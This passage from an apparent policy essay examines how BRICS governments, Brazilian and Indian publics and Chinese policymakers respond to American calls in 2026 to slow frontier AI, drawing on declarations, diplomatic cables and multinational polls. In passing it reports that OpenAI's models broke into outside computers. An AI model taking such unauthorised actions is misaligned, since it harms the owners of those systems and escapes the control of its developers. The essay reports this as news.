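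The BRICS leaders' New Delhi Declaration of 12 September 2026 is a harder test. They adopted it on the day Amodei published his essay, so the essay is very unlikely to have influenced them, but OpenAI had disclosed its models' break-in more than seven weeks earlier. People's Daily Online's *BRICS leaders adopt joint declaration at summit in New Delhi* (2026) reported that the leaders recognised AI's "immense opportunities" for growth and sustainable development. A longer summary in Chinese, 人民网's *金砖国家领导人第十八次会晤新德里宣言（摘要）* (2026), adds that they considered AI essential to a fair and prosperous future, particularly for the global South, and praised China's World AI Conference in Shanghai. The Irish Times' *AI might kill us all but we want it* (2026) took its headline from the contrast with the mood in America. Both accounts of the declaration are summaries, so they are better evidence of what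 the leaders emphasised than of what they left out.

China's membership of BRICS may be one reason the leaders did not seek limits on others. BRICS works by consensus, so any call for frontier developers to slow down would have needed Beijing's agreement. Members had to negotiate over differences between Iran and the United Arab Emirates on the conflict in West Asia before they could adopt the 2026 text, according to Business Standard's *Brics adopts Delhi Declaration by consensus* (2026). A BRICS text therefore shows what no member was prepared to block, and India or Brazil might ask for more if it were drafting alone. Larger meetings have the same problem. The declaration from the AI summit in Delhi in February 2026 had 86 signatories, including the United States and China, and contained no concrete commitments to regulate, according to eNCA's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy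 and robust AI'* (2026).

These governments may also think, like the adopter whose officials cut the risk to a quarter, that the danger doesn't outweigh what they gain from foreign models. A joint statement from the BRICS Science Academies Forum (2026) gives this some support. Thirteen national academies endorsed it, eight from member countries and five from partners. They discussed tuberculosis screening, weather forecasts, crop advice and disaster warnings, and wanted their countries to be "active contributors to AI development, not merely adopters". They also raised bias, privacy and the effect on jobs, but not loss of control or mass-casualty misuse. Their subject was sustainable development, which partly explains the omission. Even so, scientists of this standing would have to voice concern about these risks for it to spread through research.

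Some writers in BRICS countries also object to putting AI regulation ahead of access. Jiang Qingquan of Xiamen University of Technology said in China Daily's *BRICS pivotal in formulating AI rules* (2026) that global discussion had often fixated on security risks and neglected the development gap. He wanted all countries to have access to AI before anyone discussed regulating it. A government that agrees may see a limit on frontier training as a way to preserve countries' current ranking in AI.

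China Daily is a state newspaper, and China benefits from this argument because it supplies AI to the countries concerned. According to China Daily, a China-BRICS centre for AI cooperation has trained 105 senior officials from 58 countries and arranged 55 events to match AI companies with customers. An adopter that relies more on cheap models from a close follower loses more if the follower stops. Greater reliance would raise the adopter's gain from other states' frontier AI above 3 in the table and weaken its support for limits.

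The BRICS texts thus support half of the prediction. The BRICS governments promoted AI at home but showed little interest in restraining anyone else. Either China's effective veto or a low estimate of the danger could explain this lack of interest, and a statement drafted by adopters alone would help distinguish these explanations.

### Parties, courts, states and lobbies

The table treats each country as a single actor, but a country's laws result from bargaining among many. In *Veto Players* (2002), George Tsebelis uses the term "veto players" for the people and bodies that must agree before a policy can change. The more veto players a country has, and the further apart their views, the harder change becomes. On this version of the argument, an American proposal would face different obstacles in each country, and those obstacles would affect its chances more than its merits would.

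In Brazil, no president's party has held a majority in Congress since 1990, so a government bill needs support from parties that want something in return. An Indian government with a secure majority can pass a law quickly, but the Supreme Court may strike it down. India's states also run the police and most public hospitals, which would carry out many AI rules. China has no opposition parties or independent courts to block a law, but its ministries compete for authority over AI and its provinces for AI investment.

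Industry lobbies matter because the costs of a safety rule fall on a few companies while the benefits are spread across everyone. Those companies know what they stand to lose and have the money to fight the rule. In a country without frontier laboratories, however, a rule on testing frontier models would apply mostly to foreign developers, who have less influence over legislators. The domestic opposition would come from start-ups that build on those models and from banks or software firms that don't want to wait longer for their release. Such a country might therefore face less political opposition than the United States does if it requires tests before release.

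Institutions can also help an imported idea. A federal system gives advocates several governments to approach, and American states passed AI safety laws while the federal government was unwilling to regulate. A court can force a reluctant ministry to act. If domestic institutions decide the outcome, the timing of AI laws should follow elections and coalition bargains more closely than open letters. The same American proposal should also lead to different laws in different countries, perhaps product licensing in one and a right to sue developers in another.

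### The dispute over who pays for climate policy

For more than thirty years, governments have accepted that climate change is a shared danger but disagreed about who should pay to reduce it. In the United Nations climate convention of 1992, they agreed on "common but differentiated responsibilities", meaning that every country should act but richer ones should do more. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 set binding emissions targets only for industrialised countries. India and China argued that those countries had caused most of the warming and that Indians and Chinese people still emitted far less per head.

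Before the Kyoto Protocol was adopted, the US Senate voted 95 to 0 against any climate treaty that bound America without new commitments from developing countries on the same timetable. The Clinton administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate. American diplomats had helped negotiate an agreement that the Senate would not accept. In the Paris Agreement of 2015, governments avoided this problem by letting each country set its own target.

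Agreement about climate science has not settled how countries should divide the cost of cutting emissions. 人民网 reported that BRICS leaders meeting in New Delhi in September 2026 repeated the principle of differentiated responsibilities and opposed carbon border charges, which tax imports according to the emissions from making them. Similarly, American advocates who convinced Indian officials that frontier AI was dangerous would still have to say what India would get in return for going without more capable models.

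Developing countries did ask for limits on others in the climate talks. In 1994, before Kyoto, an alliance of small island states proposed that industrialised countries cut their carbon dioxide emissions to 20% below the 1990 level by 2005. Larger developing countries told rich countries to cut first while they themselves expanded their power supply. The table predicts this combination for adopters, but the BRICS statements on AI lack it. The most likely reason for the difference is that a poor country can use a rich country's AI models but gets nothing from the emissions of its power stations.

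The comparison has limits. Governments can count tonnes of carbon dioxide and argue over shares of the total, but they have no agreed unit for the risk from a training run. Every country produces emissions, so a climate agreement needs very wide participation to work. But only a few companies, most of them in the United States and China, train frontier models, so a pause would need far fewer governments to agree, provided the American and Chinese governments were among them.

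## The view that American advocacy is distrusted abroad or undercut by Washington

Many American calls to slow AI down come from the leading companies, which invites suspicion. If every developer stopped today, those companies would stay ahead. Strict rules could also help them, because large companies can afford tests and lawyers that small rivals cannot.

A second argument is that the US government undercuts American campaigners. Foreign officials deal with American diplomats far more often than with campaigners, and in 2026 those diplomats had orders to sell American AI. Even a campaign that nobody suspected of self-interest would have had to compete with their sales pitch.

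### The charge that leaders want to freeze the ranking

Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) is a detailed Chinese statement of the charge. Five researchers published it on 17 June and began with the timing of Anthropic's call for a way to pause. Anthropic had filed confidentially for a stock market listing on 1 June, a week after a funding round that valued it at $965 billion. It published the call on 4 June and released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June.

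The researchers argued that a reputation for safety adds to Anthropic's valuation, and that the figures the company offered as a warning, such as the share of its code that Claude writes, also advertised its technology to investors. They complained that Anthropic had shown only a vague willingness to slow its own work, and cited analysts who said a pause would keep out new competitors and prolong the company's lead.

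They also pointed to Anthropic's work for the US state, a reason that carries more weight in Shanghai than in San Francisco. Claude was the first frontier model cleared for the government's classified networks. The researchers cited a Financial Times report that Anthropic had placed six engineers at the National Security Agency to help it use Mythos and design offensive cyber operations. Anthropic refuses to let Claude conduct mass surveillance of Americans or run fully autonomous weapons, but the researchers thought these limits mainly protect people in the United States. They warned that a pause led by companies could become a tool of competition between states.

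When Anthropic refused to drop those limits in February, the president told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Anthropic said the dispute would cost it billions of dollars in revenue. The Fudan University researchers treated this too as part of the company's branding, but if both profits and losses count as marketing, nothing Anthropic does could disprove the charge.

Much of their scepticism came from America. They quoted Sacks, who accused Anthropic of using fear of AI to suppress cheaper open-source rivals, and Altman, who had called its approach "fear-based marketing". Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren't convinced* also quoted Noah Giansiracusa, a mathematician at Bentley University in Massachusetts, who did not think the call was genuine. American doubts about the warning reached Shanghai within two weeks of its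 release. Altman later sided with Amodei.

The charge that leaders want favourable rules is strongest when it concerns the testing of open-weight models. According to Fortune (2026), companies working with these models were unsure whether they could submit them to the White House's voluntary testing scheme. Some feared that customers would move to closed models that seemed to have government approval. Chinese developers have relied heavily on open-weight releases, so a scheme designed around closed models could put them at a disadvantage abroad even if nobody intended it.

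An Indian version of the charge is milder. In *BRICS missed the AI labs slow down warning. India should not*, published in the Delhi newspaper The Pioneer, MK (2026) wrote that a pause must not become "a device for American and Chinese companies to preserve their lead". MK still wanted India to propose a temporary, verifiable pause, with independent evaluators inside the laboratories and agreed capability levels that trigger more tests or a halt. MK also saw the involvement of company leaders, "the people running the race", as a reason to believe the warning.

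Officials in India or Brazil could recognise the dangers of a technology and still reject an agreement that gave higher status to the states that developed it first. India never signed the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a weapon before 1967, and its governments have long called the treaty discriminatory. Brazil refused to join until 1998.

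Some critics think a slowdown would help China. *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* (Leavy, 2026) takes this view, and *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?* (Das, 2026) quotes the same worry in India, that China might go ahead if the United States stopped. These critics have in mind a slowdown by American companies alone, which would help China catch up, while the Fudan researchers have in mind a joint halt, which would preserve whatever lead the Americans had.

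### Whether the proposals bind the leaders first

Defenders of the campaign answer that many of its supporters are employees acting against their companies' commercial interest, and often their own. Coxon, for example, gave up shares by resigning. There is weaker evidence that most of the other employees acted against either interest. They risked little by signing the July statement, since it included no call for a slowdown and two of the employers endorsed it. A government that distrusts the companies has no strong reason to treat the statement as independent of them.

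The companies' actions in September are better evidence. Amodei's promise to act without waiting for others partly addresses the complaint about vague willingness. Altman put off OpenAI's listing, but Anthropic kept preparing its own. Basu reported that Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion while warning of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". The warning is weak evidence of whether Anthropic is sincere, because companies routinely list every serious risk in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

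However, even a sincere proposal can preserve the current ranking of states. In the three-state example, a joint pause helped the leader and hurt the close follower. Whether a real agreement would do the same depends on what it counts as stopping.

Suppose that one laboratory's best model can finish tasks that take a skilled person 40 hours, and a rival's can finish tasks that take 30. A standstill would stop both laboratories and preserve the gap between them. A 40-hour ceiling would stop only the leader at first, and the rival could continue until it caught up. The claim that the proposals would bind the leaders first is therefore true of a ceiling but not of a standstill.

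Anthropic's June proposal, in which developers at or near the frontier would slow or pause together, is closer to a standstill. MK's capability levels are closer to a ceiling, which would suit India because its companies could keep building. But if models that can do 40-hour tasks are already dangerous, a ceiling at that level would let a second developer build one. An agreement could set the ceiling lower, but then the leader would have to withdraw a model it already has.

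The terms of a slowdown matter most to China, which has nearly caught up with the United States. *As the West mulls slowing AI down, will China follow suit* (Hajdari, 2026) reports that Stanford University's AI Index put the best American model only 2.7% ahead of the best Chinese one in March 2026. A standstill would keep China in second place when it is close to taking the lead.

### What Washington told its diplomats

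On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to block all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic withdrew both models from all its customers. The government lifted the ban later that month, but foreign politicians had seen how quickly they could lose access. Christophe Grudler, a member of the European Parliament, said that the United States held "a real 'kill-switch'" over essential technologies.

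Secretary of State Marco Rubio responded with a cable to American diplomats dated 16 July. Reuters reviewed the cable, and ARY News carried its report as *Marco Rubio tells diplomats to play down talk of US tech* (2026). Rubio told diplomats to present American AI products as the best available and to counter arguments for AI sovereignty, a state's wish to own or control the AI systems, data and computing power it depends on. They were to say that building rival systems from scratch wasted time and resources. He also told them to oppose rules that restrict American technology companies' access to markets or require the companies to keep data in the country or follow local content standards.

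The cable gave diplomats an answer to the "kill switch" charge, which was that pausing narrow uses of a very powerful technology, or testing it for 30 days before release, did not amount to a kill switch. Diplomats had to defend testing, one of the advocates' demands, as a harmless feature of American policy, but did not have to recommend it to other governments. When Reuters asked about the cable, the State Department pointed to an editorial by Jacob Helberg, its under secretary for economic affairs. He had called efforts to replace American technology with native AI "backward and counterproductive", according to The Jerusalem Post's *Marco Rubio tells US diplomats to push back*.

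Rubio's cable went out twelve days before laboratory staff published their July statement. Within two weeks, a ministry in Delhi or Brasília could have heard that it should buy American AI with confidence and that the people building it wanted help to slow its development. The cable came from a government that can impose tariffs and restrict chip exports, but Edward Fishman of the Council on Foreign Relations told Reuters that the administration's use of tariffs and sanctions against friends as well as enemies made its message "a tough sell".

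The State Department also drafted a letter that conflicts more directly with pacing. AsiaOne's *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race* (2026), a Reuters report, said the letter would warn 35 governments that they could not belong to both an American-led AI coalition and China's rival organisation. Reuters could not establish when, or in what form, the department would send it. Chinese observers called the demand coercive in *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published by China's state-run Global Times. A joint pause needs governments that can work with both Washington and Beijing, and the letter would have penalised those that tried.

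### After the White House Accord

The accord of 29 September gave American diplomats something new to say about safety but did not change what Washington wanted from other governments. Trump rejected calls to work with China on AI safety when he announced the accord, according to The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026). Basu reported that he also vowed on the day of the signing not to "stifle" AI.

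On 23 November Rubio sent another cable, which Reuters also saw, about the Cloud Act. This 2018 law lets American officials seek data from American companies even when they store it abroad. According to EUalive's *Rubio tells diplomats to defend U.S. data access law* (2026), he told diplomats to raise the matter with foreign governments by 19 December. Rubio objected to French and proposed EU rules that he said shut American suppliers out of sensitive work. This was at least the fourth time in a year that he had told his staff to fight attempts to regulate, replace or criticise American technology companies.

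The November cable was about data and public contracts, so it does not show that Washington opposed safety tests abroad. Other instructions may have stayed secret. The known ones set out the same position before and after the accord, and a foreign official would have had little reason to think that the US government now wanted other countries to restrain frontier AI.

### Ignored, counterproductive or helpful to sovereignty

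Critics of American advocacy often merge three claims that each need different evidence: that foreign governments ignore it, that it backfires, and that it strengthens sovereignty policies its supporters never intended.

| Claim | What would have to be true | What would show it |
|---|---|---|
| Governments ignore it | Policy is the same as it would have been without the campaign | Officials knew of the proposals and decided without using or answering them |
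| It backfires | Governments move away from testing, audits or pacing because Americans asked for them | Officials drop earlier support and give the American source as a reason |
| It strengthens sovereignty policy | Governments fund domestic AI or restrict foreign suppliers because of the warnings | Plans drawn up after the warnings, with papers or speeches that cite them |

Some evidence supports the claim that governments ignore the campaign. The September BRICS declaration offered no restraint on frontier development, as MK complained, although Anthropic's June proposal and the July statement had come out well before it. In CNA's *Global calls to slow AI advancement are growing* (2026), analysts said that wider adoption and its consequences were a more immediate concern for India than a slowdown. The argument did reach the Indian press. *The AI Slowdown debate is back* (2026), in the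 Indian environmental magazine Down To Earth, explained why researchers wanted safety work to catch up. Such coverage does not show that any ministry acted on the argument.

The claim that American advocacy backfires has the least evidence. The Fudan analysis contains the kind of suspicion that could cause a backfire, but it is the work of academics and does not report that any Chinese official turned against a pause after favouring one. Trump's hostility isn't evidence of a backfire either, because his administration had resisted a slowdown before the September appeals. Researchers could test the claim more directly by showing Indian or Brazilian officials the same testing proposal, telling some that it came from an American laboratory and others that it came from their own country's scientists. Lower support in the first group would be evidence that an American label does harm.

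Sovereignty policies gained support in 2026, but mainly because of the US government. In India, the suspension of Fable 5 led to calls for a $5 billion annual fund for domestic AI, according to *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* (Stan, 2026). *The Anthropic Suspension* (Singh, 2026) also reported calls from industry leaders and policymakers to depend less on foreign systems. These calls were a reaction to an export order, and India's sovereignty movement already existed. The European Commission published Europe's main proposal, a plan to reduce dependence on foreign cloud providers, on 3 June (*Rubio Memo Tells Diplomats To Challenge Foreign CLOUD Act Objections*, EconoTimes, 2026), before both the export order and Anthropic's call for a pause.

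Advocacy may still have contributed indirectly to the order that alarmed India. Anthropic had publicised Mythos's hacking ability since April, and the US government cited national security when it restricted the models. No public document shows that Anthropic's warnings contributed to the order, and the company opposed it, arguing that other companies' models had the same capability.

Greater sovereignty would make pacing harder if India trained its own frontier models, since any agreement would then need another party, but not necessarily otherwise. In *The fable lesson*, Yadav (2026) argued against doing so because India lacks the computing power and the chip industry. He wanted India to bargain with the size of its market, which is too large for any global AI company to ignore. India could use the same leverage to demand safety tests, though Yadav's concern was access.

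## Do the publics of these countries disagree about AI?

Campaigners whom foreign ministries distrust could still appeal to foreign voters. Under the theory of norms described earlier, a country is unlikely to change much without a substantial domestic movement, and a movement is easier to build where many people already worry about AI. Polls show majority support for regulating AI almost everywhere, but people in different countries disagree about how worrying AI is, whether their own government can handle it, and whether the rules should be international. Pollsters have also asked much more often about AI in daily life than about loss of control over frontier models.

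### A survey experiment in seven countries

The best evidence on which AI rules people want comes from an experiment that Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), two political scientists at Swedish universities, reported in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*. The polling company Dynata recruited 14,239 adults, with at least 2,000 each in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States, and questioned them in December 2025. Anthropic opened the 2026 campaign six months later, so the answers show public opinion before the campaign rather than its effects.

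The researchers first asked people how strongly they agreed that AI requires regulation. Average support was clearly above the midpoint of the scale in all seven countries, highest in China, Britain and the United States and lowest in India and South Africa. Agreeing with such a statement requires no trade-offs, so the researchers also used a conjoint design, in which people choose between packages of features and researchers infer from those choices which features matter to them.

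Each respondent saw pairs of imaginary regulations. In the published example, government authorities would develop one regulation, which would apply nationally and strengthen people's safety against AI harms. Technology firms would develop the other, which would apply internationally and strengthen technological innovation. The respondent picked one and then rated both from 1 to 7.

Someone who picks the safety proposal here may care about safety, but may also trust governments more than companies or dislike international rules, so one choice isn't enough to tell why they picked it. The researchers combined the features at random, so another person might have to choose between safety rules from technology firms and innovation rules from governments. Each respondent made nine choices, three each about AI in the workplace, in policing and in warfare, for about 128,000 choices in all. Safety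 proposals appeared equally often with each kind of author and each level of authority, so if people chose them more often, safety must have been the reason.

People chose safety proposals about 56% of the time and innovation proposals about 44%, a gap of 12 percentage points. The gaps in favour of governments over firms and of international over national rules were only about a quarter as large. The 12-point gap understates how much people cared about safety, because in about 43% of the pairs both proposals had the same purpose, so people couldn't choose between safety and innovation. Dividing 12 by the remaining 57% gives a gap of about 21 points, which means that when the proposals differed in purpose, people chose safety about 60% of the time and innovation about 40%.

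### Safety, companies and borders

The preference for safety was strongest in Britain, Germany and the United States, somewhat weaker in Brazil and South Africa, and modest in India. Chinese respondents leaned the same way, but the result was not statistically significant (p = 0.072). If Chinese people were indifferent, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 7% of the time, and researchers usually want less than 5%. The sample of about 2,000 therefore could not rule out indifference, but the result does not show that Chinese people are indifferent. Lundgren and Tallberg suggest that people in China and India give more weight to economic growth.

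Respondents in China, Germany, Britain and the United States wanted governments rather than technology firms to develop the rules. Indians and South Africans had no clear preference, and Brazilians slightly preferred the firms. The researchers argue that people look to other bodies when they doubt that their state can manage a complex technology. This matters for American advocates who want a public authority with the power to block dangerous models, because Brazilians who want safer AI may not want their government to be in charge of it.

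People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules to national ones. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national rules, so neither public favored international rules in the two countries most needed for a pause. The public in India and Brazil seems more open to international rules than the BRICS leaders were in 2025, when they stressed each country's right to write its own.

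These results are weaker evidence about concern for AI safety than about attitudes to regulation in general. The three settings bring to mind lost jobs, police surveillance and weapons that act without human control, so someone who chose safety may have been thinking of a harm such as street surveillance. None of the settings involves a laboratory losing control of a frontier model, and the researchers did not ask about slowing development.

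People who thought AI risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally preferred safety more strongly, whether they were on the left or the right. Convincing people that AI is dangerous might therefore increase demand for safety rules among supporters of any party. But the study only measured these beliefs and did not try to change them, so a cautious temperament could explain both the belief and the preference. The study also compares AI with nuclear power, where dramatic events have strongly affected opinion, which suggests that an accident might change people's views more than an open letter would.

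Respondents with high incomes, degrees and professional or managerial jobs preferred safety less strongly than other respondents. Most senior officials belong to this group, so they may be less cautious about AI than the public they serve.

### How worried people are

*How People Around the World View AI* (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025) reports answers to a simpler question from the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation. In the first half of 2025, Pew asked adults in 25 countries whether the growing use of AI in daily life made them more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. Half of Americans and 48% of Brazilians were more concerned than excited, compared with 19% of Indians and 16% of South Koreans. The median across the 25 countries was 34%. Pew did not survey China.

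The table sets answers from Pew's survey (the two columns of percentages) beside the experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg.

| Country | Mainly concerned about AI | Trust own country to regulate AI | Preference for safety over innovation | Preferred author of rules | Preferred level of rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 50% | 44% | Strong | Government | No clear preference |
| Brazil | 48% | 36% | Medium | Firms, slightly | International |
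| Britain | 39% | 57% | Strong | Government | International |
| South Africa | 30% | 64% | Medium | No clear preference | International |
| Germany | 29% | 70% | Strong | Government | International |
| India | 19% | 89% | Modest | No clear preference | International |
| China | Not surveyed | Not surveyed | Not significant | Government | National |

Germans were much less worried about AI than Brazilians but had a stronger preference for safety. Individuals who see more risk in AI tend to want safer rules, but a country with more worried people does not necessarily want stricter ones. Unease about AI in daily life therefore does not reliably predict what regulation people would accept.

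Pew repeated the question in 37 countries between February and June 2026. A median of 37% were mainly concerned and 41% were equally concerned and excited, according to The News International's *Do people trust China more than the US on AI?* (2026). This median is not comparable with the earlier one because Pew had added many countries. A Russian summary, APN's *Люди по всему миру рассказали, чего они ожидают от ИИ* (2026), puts concern at 52% in both Brazil and the United States, so Brazilian concern had risen four points in a year. The increase of recent years came mainly from young people, who had been far less concerned than their elders. In 2025, 32% of Brazilians under 35 were mainly concerned, compared with 60% of those aged 50 or over.

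In the United States, the largest increase in public concern about AI followed the release of ChatGPT. Pew Research Center's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time* shows the share of Americans who are mainly concerned rising from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023. It was still 52% in late June 2026. Alarm grew inside American AI labs in 2026, but by this measure public concern did not rise with it, at least before the July statement.

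The British research company Public First asked a different question and found a larger change in opinion. In 2025, 40% of Americans thought AI would make society better and 36% thought it would make society worse (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*). In 2026, the figures were 31% and 40%. Among Americans aged 18 to 24, optimists outnumbered pessimists by 4 points in 2025, but pessimists led by 13 points in 2026.

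Public First's 2026 poll, published in June, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries. Its results bear more directly on AI safety than Pew's do. Just over a third of respondents put AI development among their top concerns for the next five years, ahead of immigration and energy security, according to GZERO Media's *AI becomes a top global concern*. Their most common fears included job losses, misuse by bad actors and loss of human control over advanced AI, and many described scenarios in which AI "takes control". American campaigners would therefore be raising concerns that many people abroad already have.

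But many of the same people expect AI to do more good than harm. Respondents in the United States and Canada were the most negative about its effect on society, while Nigerians were the most positive, followed by people in Vietnam, India and Brazil. Brazilians' optimism seems at odds with their high level of concern in Pew's surveys, but a person can be uneasy about AI in daily life and still expect it to improve the country's hospitals and schools.

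Gallup also found that more adults felt positive about AI than negative in 34 of the 37 countries it polled (Chalfant, 2026, *Adults worldwide feel more positive on AI, poll finds*). Diego-Rosell (2026), in *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use*, noted high worry in Western countries. In much of the rest of the world, a campaign that treats AI mainly as a threat would be asking people to give up something they look forward to, while a campaign for testing before release would not.

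### Whom people trust

Polls also show how American campaigners might be received, though they measure trust in the US government rather than in campaigners. In 2025, 64% of Indians trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, one of the highest figures outside America, while only 35% of Brazilians did. Poushter and colleagues found that 58% of Brazilians who were mainly excited about AI trusted the United States on this, but only 30% of those who were mainly concerned did. The concerned group is also the most likely to welcome a warning about AI. Advocates who openly oppose the White House might escape some of this distrust.

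By 2026, people in some poorer countries trusted China more than the United States or the European Union to regulate AI. Across seven middle-income countries surveyed by Pew, a median of 43% trusted China, 35% the United States and 34% the European Union, The News International reported. Respondents in Bangladesh, Malaysia, Pakistan and Sri Lanka were among those who trusted China most.

Public First found that people in 11 of the 15 countries it surveyed, including Canada, France and Britain, thought China was already ahead in AI. Most respondents in India and Japan put the United States first. Where people believe China leads, an American call for a joint slowdown may sound like a request from the losing side.

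In the same poll, more than three-quarters of respondents thought it important to keep their data inside their own country, according to The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race*, and people trusted models from their own country most. Yet most of those who said they distrusted American models were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. A politician could use these opinions to justify a national AI programme more easily than a pause in AI development.

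### Why India looks calm in one poll and alarmed in another

Pew's figure of 19% makes India one of the least worried countries in the world, but other polls place it among the most worried. GlobeScan's *Global Divide in AI Sentiment* reported that 40% of Generation Z respondents in India called the dangers of AI "very serious" in the summer of 2025, the same share as in the United States, compared with 23% in Brazil and 13% in China. Outlook Business' *High Awareness, Higher Anxiety* described a survey by the research company Forrester in which 45% of respondents in India's large cities saw AI as a serious threat to society, compared with 36% of Australians and 28% of Singaporeans. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* found, using Ipsos polling, that nervousness about AI rose by 14 points in India between 2024 and 2025, more than in any other country surveyed.

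These polls sampled different groups of Indians. Pew interviewed a nationally representative sample face to face, and only 46% had heard even a little about AI. Forrester surveyed city residents, and 95% knew about it. GlobeScan surveyed online and reported only on young people. Stanford HAI warns that online surveys in emerging economies can include too many young, urban and educated people. This also applies to Lundgren and Tallberg's experiment, which set quotas for age, gender and education but drew on online panels, so its Indian results describe people in Bengaluru better than villagers in Bihar.

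About a quarter of Indian respondents also gave Pew no answer when asked whether they were more concerned or excited about AI. Excluding them raises the share who are mainly concerned from 19% to 26%, compared with 51% in Brazil when calculated the same way. Missing answers explain only a small part of the difference between the two countries.

The wording of the questions explains more. Pew let people say they were equally concerned and excited, and 39% of Indians did. GlobeScan asked Indians how serious a global problem "the dangers of artificial intelligence" were, which leaves out the benefits. The same person could call the dangers very serious in GlobeScan's poll and tell Pew that she was as excited as she was concerned.

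Trust in government may be another reason. Poushter and colleagues found that 89% of Indians trusted their country to regulate AI, the highest share in the survey, and 71% trusted it a lot. People who expect the state to control a danger have less reason to worry about it. In 19 countries, people mainly excited about AI trusted their government more than people mainly concerned about it. India was not one of the 19, perhaps because almost everyone there expressed trust, so the explanation is plausible but unproven. Some people may also hesitate to criticise the government to an interviewer at their door.

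Fear of losing work follows a different pattern. In Pew's 2026 survey, Indians were less worried about it than people in other countries, according to Business Standard's *India less worried about AI job losses than other countries* (2026). Such fears were generally more common in richer countries, and younger Indians were more worried than older ones.

South Korea is a better example of a country where people fear for jobs but seem calm about AI overall. Only 16% of South Koreans were mainly concerned about AI in 2025, but a year later 76% expected it to reduce the number of jobs and 54% expected it to widen the gap between rich and poor, according to APN. A country can therefore score low on Pew's general question even if its people worry strongly about particular harms. But a government could respond to fears about jobs with retraining and unemployment benefits, without testing frontier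 models.

### Whether concern leads to laws

Public concern about AI does not track legislation in these countries. Brazilians were more worried than Indians, but Brazil's AI bill has stalled in Congress, while India's government turned towards an AI law in 2026 with one of the calmest publics in Pew's survey. South Korea, where the fewest people were mainly concerned, has had a general AI law in force since January 2026. The United States, where concern was as high as anywhere in the survey, has no comparable federal law. Germans and Italians live under the same EU AI Act, although 29% of Germans and 50% of Italians were mainly concerned.

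A few countries are too small a sample to rule out an effect of public opinion. Lawmakers may respond to it years later, or it may influence what a law contains more than when it passes. The laws also differ in purpose, and some exist partly to promote the AI industry. Still, an advocate who chose countries by their level of public worry would have picked Brazil over India and South Korea, the two countries where governments were acting.

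Many people can worry about AI without making it a priority. A Brazilian voter can feel uneasy about AI and still choose a candidate because of crime or food prices, so a legislator who lets an AI bill wait loses very few votes. Melbourne Business School's *Key findings on public attitudes towards AI* reported that 70% of people across 47 countries thought AI regulation was necessary, while only 43% thought their country's existing laws were sufficient. Many governments have left that demand unmet with little political damage.

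In Brazil, distrust of the state further weakens the demand for a law. Only a third of Brazilians who were mainly concerned about AI, and so had the strongest motive to ask for a law, trusted their country to regulate it effectively, compared with 48% of those who were mainly excited. This is consistent with the slight Brazilian preference for self-regulation in the seven-country experiment.

India's government has much more freedom. Because 89% of the public trusts the country to regulate AI, the government could probably introduce tests for frontier models, or decide against them, without a backlash. American advocates would therefore need to take the same argument to a different audience in each country. In India, they have more to gain from persuading officials than from a public campaign. In Brazil, the public is worried, but local groups would have to turn that worry into organised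 pressure on Congress and convince people that a Brazilian regulator could regulate AI effectively.

### What the polls cannot yet show about September 2026

Finding out whether the warnings of September 2026 changed foreign opinion would require asking similar samples the same question before and after them. No pollster appears to have done this outside the United States. Publication dates can mislead. Pew's newest results appeared in Lippert (2026), *Globally, More People Expect AI to Cause Job Loss Than Growth*, five days after Amodei's essay, but Pew had finished its interviews in June. Gallup published its results ten days after the essay, but a poll of 37 countries takes much longer than that to carry out.

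Some annual polls show opinion of AI abroad getting worse. The share of Britons excited by products that use AI fell by eight points between 2025 and 2026, to 29%, and 62% said such products made them nervous, according to Ipsos' *The British reserve*. The average across 32 countries was 51% excited and 50% nervous. A yearly comparison cannot separate the effect of American warnings from that of redundancies, deepfakes or unpopular bank chatbots.

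If concern has risen when Pew next asks its question, the cause will still be hard to identify, because the laboratory leaders' warnings and their models' attacks on outside computers were in the news at the same time. Comparing countries would help. If concern rose mainly where newspapers had covered Amodei's essay heavily, and not where they had covered only the attacks, the campaign was probably part of the cause. A similar rise everywhere would more likely reflect an event that affected all the countries.

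## Does Chinese policy respond to outside argument?

Voters worried about AI cannot remove China's leaders, who face no competitive elections and do not let independent groups organise around that worry. American arguments can reach these leaders only through officials and the experts those officials consult. Even so, the language of Chinese policy has moved closer to the American warnings. In July 2024 the Communist Party devoted a single clause to AI oversight, and in November 2026 its theory journal published a warning that AI might threaten human survival. Chinese developers' legal duties changed much less, and most of them concern the content that models generate for the public.

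### Who makes AI policy in China

The party leadership sets the direction of policy. The Central Committee, which has about 200 voting members, issues long decisions at its plenums. The Politburo, an inner group of about two dozen, holds study sessions at which a scholar lectures and Xi Jinping states the party's line. Ministries, often competing with one another, then turn these general statements into rules. The planning and industry ministries want companies to use AI throughout the economy. According to *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them* (Sheehan and Singer, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment study, the country's most powerful AI regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which polices online content.

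Much of the technical detail in Chinese AI policy comes from TC260, a standards committee under the CAC. In 2025 TC260 wrote the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework with the national computer emergency centre, leading laboratories and universities, and companies including Alibaba and Huawei. The framework is not binding, but TC260 can quickly turn such a text into enforceable standards, so a sentence that a scientist gets into it could become regulation fairly soon. Four months after the first version, TC260 published a draft list of the standards needed to implement it, and by October 2025 some of the listed standards on labelling AI-generated content were in force.

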